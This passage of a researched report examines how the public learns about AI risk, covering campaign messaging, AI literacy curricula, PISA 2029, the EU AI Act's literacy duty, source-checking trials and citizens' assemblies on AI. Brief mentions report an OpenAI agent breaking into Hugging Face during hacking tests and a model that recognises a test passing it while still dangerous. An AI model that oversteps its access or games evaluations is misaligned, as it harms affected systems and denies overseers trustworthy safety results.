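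The case against softening is mainly ethical. Imagine a researcher who believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, but who talks in public only about jobs because that message does better in tests. Her listeners can't judge her reasons for the 10% estimate because they never hear them. They will also have a false idea of what she thinks, even if everything she says about jobs is true. She would also mislead them if she exaggerated her 10% into "AI will probably kill us all".

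Trippenbach and colleagues recommend something close to what this researcher does, though they publish their reasons. They want campaigners to start with jobs and children, then direct public pressure towards measures that would also reduce catastrophic risk, such as independent audits. The harms they want to talk about are real, but a father who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots hasn't joined to prevent extinction, and he may stop campaigning once there is an age limit. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns could stall at this point.

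Campaigners may not need to mention extinction to win support for AI policies. Engagious found that participants supported six proposed policies, including mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Someone trying to inform voters has more reason to mention extinction, because how strict those policies should be depends partly on how bad the worst outcome could be, and voters can't take that outcome into account if they haven't heard of it.

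## What education can teach about AI risk

Schools and employers can give people far more time with a subject than a news article or a campaign can. Governments increasingly expect both to teach *AI literacy*, meaning the knowledge and skills needed to use AI, understand it and judge claims about it. Most of what governments ask for concerns everyday use, and almost none of it covers catastrophic risk.

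### The European framework for schools

In June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD published *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a voluntary framework for teaching AI literacy to pupils in primary and secondary schools. It lists 19 competences, each with classroom exercises at three levels. About ten, such as explaining how AI can amplify bias, concern understanding or judging AI, and the rest concern using, managing or building it. The division is rough, since a pupil who revises an essay with a chatbot's help also has to judge its suggestions.

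The framework gives far more attention to claims in AI output than to people's claims about AI. In one exercise, pupils check an AI tool's restaurant recommendations for their home town. In another, they compare AI-generated accounts of a historical event with trusted sources. A competence on misconceptions comes closest to covering claims about AI. For it, pupils might make a poster correcting the myth that AI is always right. No exercise asks them to compare a worried researcher's estimate with a sceptic's, or a company's safety claims with the results of an outside test.

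None of the framework's 19 competences mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control, and neither do the 17 statements of what pupils should know in its German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026). The closest is a statement that people should understand, check and regulate AI systems to maximise their benefits and minimise their harm.

Leaving human extinction out of a lesson for eight-year-olds is easy to defend. But teenagers will come across the subject online anyway, and some of what the framework teaches could confuse them when they do. One statement lists originality among the things AI lacks and only simulates. A pupil who learned that in June would have struggled to make sense of the news in September, when OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Pupils also learn that AI has no intentions. Even if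 that is true, they could wrongly conclude that an AI agent never does anything its developer didn't intend.

### The PISA test in 2029

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will cover media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) contains the first draft of the plan for the test. Students will have to evaluate content and use AI ethically in simulated online settings, including social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*.

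Judging claims will probably count for more in this test than in the school framework, because the test covers media in general. Its stated aims don't include catastrophic risk, but a simulated news feed could include a viral post about AI and extinction. Students could show that they know how to check the post without giving an opinion on the risk.

Schools tend to teach what tests measure, so PISA may influence lessons more than the voluntary framework. Some education researchers object that the test could make AI literacy a priority before anyone has agreed on what it is or shown that schools need it.

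### The duty on employers

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The European Commission later proposed replacing this duty with voluntary measures, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026), but the European Parliament resisted. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the compromise as a "binding obligation of means", which means organisations must make an effort but don't have to achieve a particular result.

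The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, now requires organisations to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. EU legislators weakened the earlier duty because they thought it didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small companies.

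Most of this training will probably be about using AI at work. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) suggests matching the training to the job. For example, an accountant who uses a chatbot would learn to check its answers, while someone overseeing a credit-scoring system would also learn when to override it.

The Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of AI's risks and possible harms, but Article 4 doesn't mention catastrophe. A developer might decide that engineers who test hacking agents should learn about loss of control, but the article doesn't specifically require it. The duty also doesn't extend to the general public, so it doesn't help a retired nurse who wants to know whether to believe Coxon's warning.

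### Tested and self-rated knowledge

Some researchers measure AI literacy by asking people how much they know, and others by testing them. The two measures can give opposite results. In 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that the more strongly people opposed genetically modified food, the better they thought they understood it and the worse they did on a science test. The researchers didn't find this pattern for climate change.

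A survey that relies on self-ratings may therefore measure confidence more than knowledge. For example, the ten "experts" at the Harvard book talk had rated themselves as experts. Tests have problems too. Interface cites a 2024 review which found that researchers had checked few AI literacy scales for anything beyond basic validity, and had not checked any across cultures.

### Lower literacy and greater enthusiasm

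People who know less about AI tend to be keener to use it, according to Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. This surprised many people. When the researchers asked 36 executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all chose those who knew more about AI.

In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test and then said how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments. On average, students with ten more correct answers rated their likely use about half a point lower on a five-point scale. The researchers found a similar pattern across 27 countries and in several online samples. But in their data on 401 people's past use of AI, the link was clear for tools such as image generators and not statistically significant for text tools like ChatGPT.

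Tully and colleagues think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. They feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem or telling a joke, and the awe makes them want to use it. When the researchers asked about tasks that don't seem to require such qualities, the relationship reversed, and people who knew more were keener to use AI.

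One of the studies also measured how much its 1,000 online participants feared AI's impact on humanity. Those with lower scores on a 17-question test were more afraid, even though they were also more interested in using AI. Each extra correct answer went with 0.09 points less fear. People with higher scores also thought AI was more capable, so their lower fear didn't come from thinking it was useless.

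These results don't show that a course would make people less afraid, because the researchers measured what people already knew rather than teaching them anything. The kind of knowledge also matters. Among the AI experts Field surveyed, those least familiar with safety concepts were the least worried. Learning how a model produces text could easily affect people's fear differently from learning the arguments about loss of control.

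### When knowledge goes with division

The deficit model assumes that people disagree about a risk mainly because they know too little. If so, those who know the most should agree the most. In 2012, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this by asking 1,540 American adults questions about basic science and numbers, and then asking them to rate the seriousness of the risk from climate change from 0 to 10.

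People with higher scores rated the risk slightly lower on average, but the trend depended on their values, which Kahan's team had also asked about. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among people who favoured equality and collective action, and with less concern among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the highest scorers.

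Kahan argued that people use their reasoning skills to defend their group's beliefs. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but it can lose them friends if their group disagrees. A farmer in a conservative town may have good personal reasons to find fault with climate science, and being good with numbers helps him do it.

Other researchers accept the pattern but dispute the explanation. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that people who want to be accurate could also end up divided if they trust different sources. The well-informed farmer may have read a great deal, most of it by writers who doubt climate change. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. Which explanation is right matters for teachers, because lessons in choosing sources could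 help people who have relied on bad ones but might do little for people who are protecting their place in a group.

The pattern also varies by country and subject. In a 2021 analysis of 64 countries, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues found that in less developed countries, more education went with stronger belief in climate change across the political spectrum. In more developed countries, the link was weaker among people with more right-wing views, but it did not reverse. In the United States, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found in 2017 that better-educated people were more divided over climate change, evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research. They found little sign of this for nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which had not become political or religious causes to the same extent.

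There is too little evidence to say whether knowing more about AI divides Democrats and Republicans. People with higher scores are less afraid on average, but that average could hide opposite trends in the two parties, as Kahan's did. A pollster could find out by adding a short AI quiz to a survey on extinction and comparing the gap between the parties among low scorers with the gap among high scorers. The gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls opened only after 2023, so AI may still be closer to nanotechnology than to climate change. If party leaders take opposite sides on extinction risk, the best-informed voters could be the first to divide.

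### Teaching people to check sources

*Lateral reading* means leaving a web page to find out what others say about its author before deciding whether to trust it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University described the habit after watching 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate websites. In one task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, with a small breakaway group that has a similar name. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but 64% of the students chose the breakaway group. The fact-checkers opened new tabs within seconds, while the students mostly stayed on the page and judged its design and references.

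Lateral reading requires no technical knowledge, which makes it well suited to judging sources on AI risk. Someone who comes across the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, for example, can learn in a minute or two what the organisation campaigns for and who funds it.

Researchers have tested lessons in lateral reading in American high schools and universities. Two larger trials, in Uganda and India, tested lessons that taught children broader skills in judging health claims. Allen Nsangi and colleagues randomly assigned 120 Ugandan primary schools to use the lessons or carry on as usual. Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues ran the Indian trial with the state government of Bihar.

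| Trial | Teaching | Result | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wineburg and colleagues, 2022 | Six 50-minute lessons; about 500 high school students, with matched comparison classes | Students who had the lessons became about twice as likely to spot questionable websites | Soon after the lessons |
| McGrew and colleagues, 2019 | Two 75-minute lessons; 67 university students | More students improved than in the comparison classes | Five weeks |
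| Nsangi and colleagues, 2017 | Nine 80-minute lessons; over 10,000 children | 69% passed a test on judging health claims, compared with 27% in other schools | One year: 80% and 52% |
| Amar and colleagues, 2025 | Four-month course; 13,500 students in 583 villages | Students got better at telling true claims from false ones | Four months: gains persisted |

The Ugandan trial is the strongest evidence that such skills can last. The gap between the groups shrank from 42 percentage points to 28 over the year, but only because the other schools improved more. The researchers wrote both the lessons and the test, which may have made the lessons look more effective than an independent test would have. In Bihar, the students' parents also became better at judging claims, and the students improved at recognising false political claims, which the course hadn't covered. This gives some reason to hope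 that people could apply general lessons in source-checking to AI.

The American trials are less conclusive because they were small, had less rigorous comparison groups, and followed students for weeks at most. The students also knew they were supposed to be evaluating something. A teenager who sees a frightening video about AI at home may not think to check it.

In 2023, Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported that people who searched online to evaluate a false news story became about 19% more likely to believe it, particularly when the search turned up unreliable sites. Students therefore need to learn how to choose among search results, as well as to leave the page they are checking. Asking a chatbot about a source is quicker, but the EBU and BBC found that chatbots often handle sources badly.

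Lateral reading can show who is making a claim and why others trust or distrust them, but it can't settle a dispute between people as well qualified as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Students need other skills for that, such as breaking the argument into steps or checking the experts' earlier forecasts. Results from forecasting training suggest that short courses can also improve these skills a little.

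### Who writes and pays for the lessons

AI companies have become important funders of teaching about AI. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, announced a training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years, so the funding comes to about $58 per teacher. Interface reports that the British government is working with Google, Microsoft and IBM to train 10 million workers by 2030.

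The European school framework also has links to industry. According to the OECD and European Union, the American nonprofit CodeAI managed the project, including the research and drafting. CodeAI, formerly Code.org, has received donations from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. One outside expert, who took part until March 2025, worked for the computer maker Lenovo. Most of the others came from universities, public bodies and education organisations. More than 2,000 people commented on the draft.

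The case for company money is mainly practical. Teachers need help now, and few education ministries can write materials as fast as the technology changes. The OECD and European Union cite a 2024 survey in which three in four teachers said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with AI. Companies also know their own products better than anyone else. If a school refuses their help and has no alternative, its pupils will still use chatbots, but without guidance.

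Critics worry about what such lessons leave out. In 2022, May van Schalkwyk and colleagues examined school programmes about drinking that the alcohol industry had funded. They found that the materials presented moderate drinking as normal and stressed young people's personal responsibility, which suited the industry. An AI company's lessons could similarly teach pupils to check a chatbot's answers but not to ask whether the company had tested the chatbot properly. Pupils would then learn to see mistakes as the user's problem, even if every sentence in the lessons were accurate. Free training can also work as advertising if teachers get used to one company's product and bring it into their classrooms.

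The European framework doesn't fit this criticism very well. In its exercises, pupils consider how chatbots use flattery and "streak" counts to keep people engaged, how much energy AI consumes, and whose interests a company's system serves. An industry that controlled the text would probably have removed some of these exercises. That the framework omits catastrophic risk isn't good evidence of industry influence either, since education officials had plenty of their own reasons to avoid the subject.

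Lessons funded by people who fear an AI catastrophe, rather than by companies, would have a different conflict of interest. They might cover loss of control in detail and give the sceptics one paragraph. Whoever funds the lessons, a school can ask for the funders' names, find out who had the final say over the text, and have a teacher with no ties to the funders check for omissions.

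## Citizens' assemblies and other informed deliberation

A *mini-public* is a group of citizens, chosen by lot, who study an issue, discuss it and report their conclusions. DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes mini-publics, counts over 1,000 worldwide. A few thousand people have spent a weekend or more studying AI together and then told a company or government what they thought.

### How a mini-public works

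Organisers begin by inviting people at random. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and the final assembly had 40 members. Most people decline, so organisers usually choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. The group may still differ in other ways, since people who are fascinated or alarmed by AI are probably more willing to give up a weekend to attend.

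Members read a briefing and discuss it in small groups, with a moderator who stops anyone from dominating. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other.

Members of a *citizens' assembly* finish by writing recommendations and voting on them. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a different method, the *deliberative poll*, in which participants answer the same survey before and after the event. A control group answers the survey both times without attending. Suppose support for licensing AI companies rises by 12 points among participants and by 8 points in the control group, perhaps because an AI agent was in the news that week. The event then accounts for only about 4 of the 12 points.

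An assembly can recommend something its organisers never thought of, but it usually can't show how much the discussion changed anyone's mind. A deliberative poll can measure this, but only for the proposals its organisers put in the survey.

### Who decides what counts as balanced

Most members arrive knowing little about AI, so whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence over them. In Fishkin's method, an advisory committee of people with opposing views checks the drafts. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names some of those who vetted the briefing for a 2025 forum on AI agents, including academics from two Indian institutions and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. For a forum on AI glasses held with Meta the same month, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) mentions a "distinguished advisory committee" but doesn't name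 its members or say whether they disagreed, so readers can't tell whether it included any of Meta's critics.

Committees normally ask for changes until everyone accepts the briefing as accurate and fair to their side. That gives each member a veto, which a stubborn member could use to remove a strong argument. Letting the majority decide would be quicker, but the majority could weaken the minority's case. On AI risk, a worried researcher might want to open with expert surveys, while a sceptic might say that those numbers are guesses and don't belong in a briefing.

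A better way to settle such a dispute is to state the facts that both sides accept and let each side write its own arguments. Each side could correct only factual errors in the other's arguments. If the two sides still disagree about a fact, the organisers can print both versions and say who supports each. Scientific assessments can supply many of the agreed facts.

Committees also influence which experts the assembly members hear. At Stanford's forums, the advisory committee supplied many of the speakers. This is convenient, but a committee that leans one way could bias both the briefing and the expert panel. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting each side choose its own speakers and letting assembly members ask for others.

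### An example of a briefing

The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, includes a briefing in its survey on AI policy. Respondents read it alone and don't discuss it, so the survey isn't a mini-public, but its briefing requires the same choices as a mini-public's. The briefing describes AI's benefits first, then "widespread concerns", and notes that some people who develop AI share them. It describes some concerns as "long term or hypothetical", such as bad actors using AI to take down energy grids or take control of military weapons. For each policy, respondents read arguments for and against before giving their own view.

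Small choices of wording in a briefing could influence readers. Mentioning that AI developers are worried makes the concerns seem more credible, while calling them "hypothetical" makes them seem less so. Briefings can also go out of date. Since July 2026, a fair one would have to mention the Hugging Face break-in.

A briefing on compulsory safety tests might set out the two sides like this:

- **For:** Outside testers may find dangers that a company has missed or has a financial reason to ignore.
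- **Against:** Testing delays useful products, and a model that recognises a test may pass it and still be dangerous.

Both arguments are sound and about the same length. A writer who gave only the first a vivid example would probably make it more persuasive than the second without saying anything false.

### Stanford's deliberative polls on AI

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford held a weekend forum on how chatbots should behave. It followed an earlier forum on rules for the metaverse, Meta's name for shared virtual worlds. According to Democracy Technologies, no private company had initiated a deliberative poll about its own products before Meta began working with Stanford. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part, with another 1,108 in control groups. They came from YouGov's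 opt-in panels, and in the United States fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov first interviewed took part.

Participants rated 38 proposals. Their ratings changed significantly more than the control group's on 4 proposals in the United States, 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany and 11 in Spain. In total, 30 of 152 comparisons were significant, while chance alone would produce about 8. So the forum changed some opinions, but it had no clear effect on most proposals. The largest change in the United States was a 0.6-point fall, on a scale from 0 to 10, in support for chatbots using past conversations without telling the user.

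Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, this time on AI agents, with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted agents to ask for consent and be open about what they were doing. Participants also became less likely to agree that AI will make people feel less lonely, but agreement with a similar statement about chatbots had risen in all four countries in 2023. The countries and the technology were different, so it's hard to say why the results differed.

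Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran three more events in autumn 2025. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one on Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. It dealt with software that makes predictions and decisions in areas such as work, housing and health care. Another event, a forum on AI agents held in partnership with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, had 503 participants in the United States and India. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical or financial tasks, but became more open to them if people had to approve the final action.

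The forum on AI glasses had 319 American participants. These are some of its results:

| Opinion or question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed glasses that always monitor their surroundings and decide for themselves what to record | 55% | 73% |
| Wanted glasses to record only when the user tells them to | 73% | 86% |
| Wanted no rules on using AI glasses in public | 36% | 24% |
| Knew what "frontier AI" means | 51% | 79% |
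| Knew what it means for a model to "hallucinate" | 38% | 55% |
| Knew how AI models learn | 40% | 47% |
| Knew what data language models use | 12% | 13% |

Participants learned vocabulary much better than they learned how AI works. Chang and colleagues also found a large gain on the meaning of "hallucination" in 2023. Someone who can define the word knows that chatbots make things up, which is useful, but may not know why.

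Some of the apparent changes of opinion came from people who had no opinion at first. Support for letting people decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public rose from 59% to 68%, but "don't know" and missing answers fell from 11% to 2%, and the average rating hardly changed. The lab's report compares participants with the control group only before the event, so the changes in the table could include effects of the news or of taking the survey twice.

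### Citizens' assemblies on AI

In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 Belgians chosen by lot met for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. They produced nine key messages (Davies, *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, 2024). One was that AI should help workers without replacing them (Bürgerrat, *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, 2024). The Belgian Federal Government (2024) gave the panel an oversight committee, tested members' knowledge of AI, and compared their attitudes before and after the panel.

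Later assemblies were also small, and most had a narrower subject. The table draws on The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

| Assembly | Members | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, September to December 2024 | 24 | AI in health care | 25 recommendations |
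| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 | AI in general | 20 proposals |
| Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington | 40 | Local government's use of AI | 35 recommendations |

The Snohomish assembly considered more than 50 recommendations and approved 35 with strong agreement. Its members put in over 1,000 hours in total, about 25 each, which is far more than people spend on an opinion poll.

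Organisers can reach more countries online, though usually in less depth. In the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, people give their own views and vote on other people's ideas. The ninth round had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The project says the dialogue isn't a nationally representative poll, so that figure doesn't describe world opinion.

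### Catastrophic risk

None of these mini-publics focused mainly on catastrophic risk. The Maryland survey came closer with its examples of energy grids and weapons. There is therefore almost no evidence of what ordinary people would conclude about loss of control after several days of hearing both sides.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop advanced AI. They compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a hunting party that can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. Everyone would prefer the stag, which stands for a slower and safer race, and hunters give up on it only when they stop trusting the others to stay.

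On this view, companies and governments would slow down if they could see their rivals doing the same. Outside evaluators could check what each company is doing, but rivals may not trust evaluators whom the company has hired to apply its own definition of danger. Landemore and Tang want an assembly independent of both companies and governments. But citizens can't inspect an AI system themselves, so they would still depend on the evaluators. It is also unclear why the Chinese government would trust an assembly more than it trusts existing international bodies.

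*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept, setting limits on officials' emergency powers in advance, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are too slow, and know too little, to diagnose a technical failure. For example, an assembly could have decided beforehand whether companies may run hacking tests on computers with a route to the internet, but it couldn't have traced how OpenAI's agent got into Hugging Face.

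AI also changes quickly, so a conclusion reached in one weekend may soon be out of date. In June 2026, a report from the University of Edinburgh recommended a standing citizens' assembly on AI for Britain. A permanent body could return to a question when the evidence changes. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make citizens' deliberation part of international decisions about AI.

### Whether people move closer together

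Discussion narrowed some differences of opinion between groups and widened others. In 2023, the gaps between chatbot users and non-users generally narrowed. But in Brazil, the gap between men and women over whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from about 7 percentage points to 14. At the forum on AI glasses, average ratings differed between urban, suburban and rural participants on ten proposals before the discussion and only two afterwards. Ratings differed by education on one proposal before the discussion and seven afterwards, but only about 14 participants had not finished high school, so a few people could have strongly affected that result.

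Averages can also hide how much people have changed their minds. If half the members of an assembly become two points more worried about AI and the other half two points less, the average stays the same even though everyone's view has changed. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) ask whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom or shifts everyone's views together. If every member becomes one point more worried, the average rises by a point, but the most worried person is still the most worried.

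The best evidence on political division and lasting effects comes from outside AI. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the proposals that had divided them most. About a year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they voted. The published results of the 2023 forum and the forum on AI glasses compare opinions only before and soon after the event, so they don't show whether changes in participants' views about AI lasted.

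That weekend is encouraging for deliberation about AI, but its participants had years of experience with subjects like health care. Few people have comparable experience with advanced AI, so participants in a deliberation about it might change their minds more easily or forget what they learned more quickly.

### Sponsors and experts

The most obvious objection to these events is that whoever pays can choose the question. Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum. In 2025, the published proposals on AI glasses were mostly about how people should use the glasses and who should make the rules, not whether companies should sell them. Governments have the same power. The Belgian Foreign Ministry organised the Belgian panel and chose AI as the subject.

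The results give critics some reason for suspicion. Across the forums of 2023, 2024 and 2025, participants in all ten national samples became 1 to 12 percentage points more likely to say that AI had a positive effect on their lives. They may have grown more comfortable with AI as they understood it better, but a briefing that spent more time on useful products than on dangers could have produced the same pattern.

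The forum on AI glasses also provides a partial reply. Participants turned strongly against glasses that control when they record, although Meta sells AI glasses and might have liked the freedom to build them. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta also supports outside researchers who evaluate the forum data. Their work can expose mistakes in the analysis, but it can't make up for questions that were left out of the forum. Letting participants add their own proposals would address that problem more directly.

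Another worry is that members will repeat what the experts tell them. Hearing from opposing experts makes that less likely, because members can't agree with all of them and can put one expert's claim to another. But members still have to choose between experts without being experts themselves, and may side with whoever speaks best. Moderation can influence them too. Stanford's online platform uses AI to manage the discussion, and 20% of participants in the forum on AI glasses agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

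Researchers could measure deference by randomly assigning groups to different expert panels. If groups that heard two worried researchers and one sceptic became much more alarmed than groups that heard one worried researcher and two sceptics, the choice of speakers would matter more than the quality of the arguments. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites experiments that separate the effects of different parts of a deliberative poll, so a test like this is feasible.

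### Reaching everyone else

Even if each of the 1,000 or so mini-publics held so far had 100 members, only about one person in 80,000 worldwide would have taken part. A mini-public can therefore inform the wider public only if other people hear its conclusions and the reasons for them from news coverage or campaigners.

From 2010, panels of about two dozen Oregon voters spent several days studying a proposal on the state ballot, then wrote a page of findings and arguments that officials sent to every household with a registered voter. The researchers Kristinn Már and John Gastil reported in 2020 that reading these pages improved voters' factual knowledge, even when the facts were awkward for their own side. A similar page on AI could reach millions of people, though it would work less well for extinction risk, because fewer of the important claims about it are settled facts.

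AI moderators could also make it cheaper to include many more participants. But *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) warns that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. A company that supplied the moderator for a debate about its own industry would have a conflict of interest.

### Whether anyone acts on the results

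Governments have responded very differently to the recommendations of mini-publics. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and the government held a referendum the next year in which 66% of voters agreed. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–20 citizens' convention on climate "without filter" but then rejected or weakened many of them. The convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

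The AI cases so far look weaker than Ireland's. Press Club Brussels reported that the Belgian panel was concerned about deepfakes and AI's environmental effects, which EU policies did not sufficiently address. The panel presented its messages on 25 May 2024, four days after EU governments gave the AI Act final approval, too late to change the law. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) summarises what participants wanted but doesn't commit the company to any particular change. Companies may still use the results in designing products, but outsiders can't easily check.

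Ignoring a mini-public can also make other citizens trust their government less. In an experiment published in 2023, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere asked 3,102 people in Belgium to react to different ways of making a political decision. Compared with when politicians decided without a mini-public, support for the political system was higher when the government adopted all of a mini-public's recommendations and lower when it adopted none. A government that sets up an assembly on AI risk should therefore promise beforehand to answer each recommendation in public, and hold the assembly while the decision is still open.
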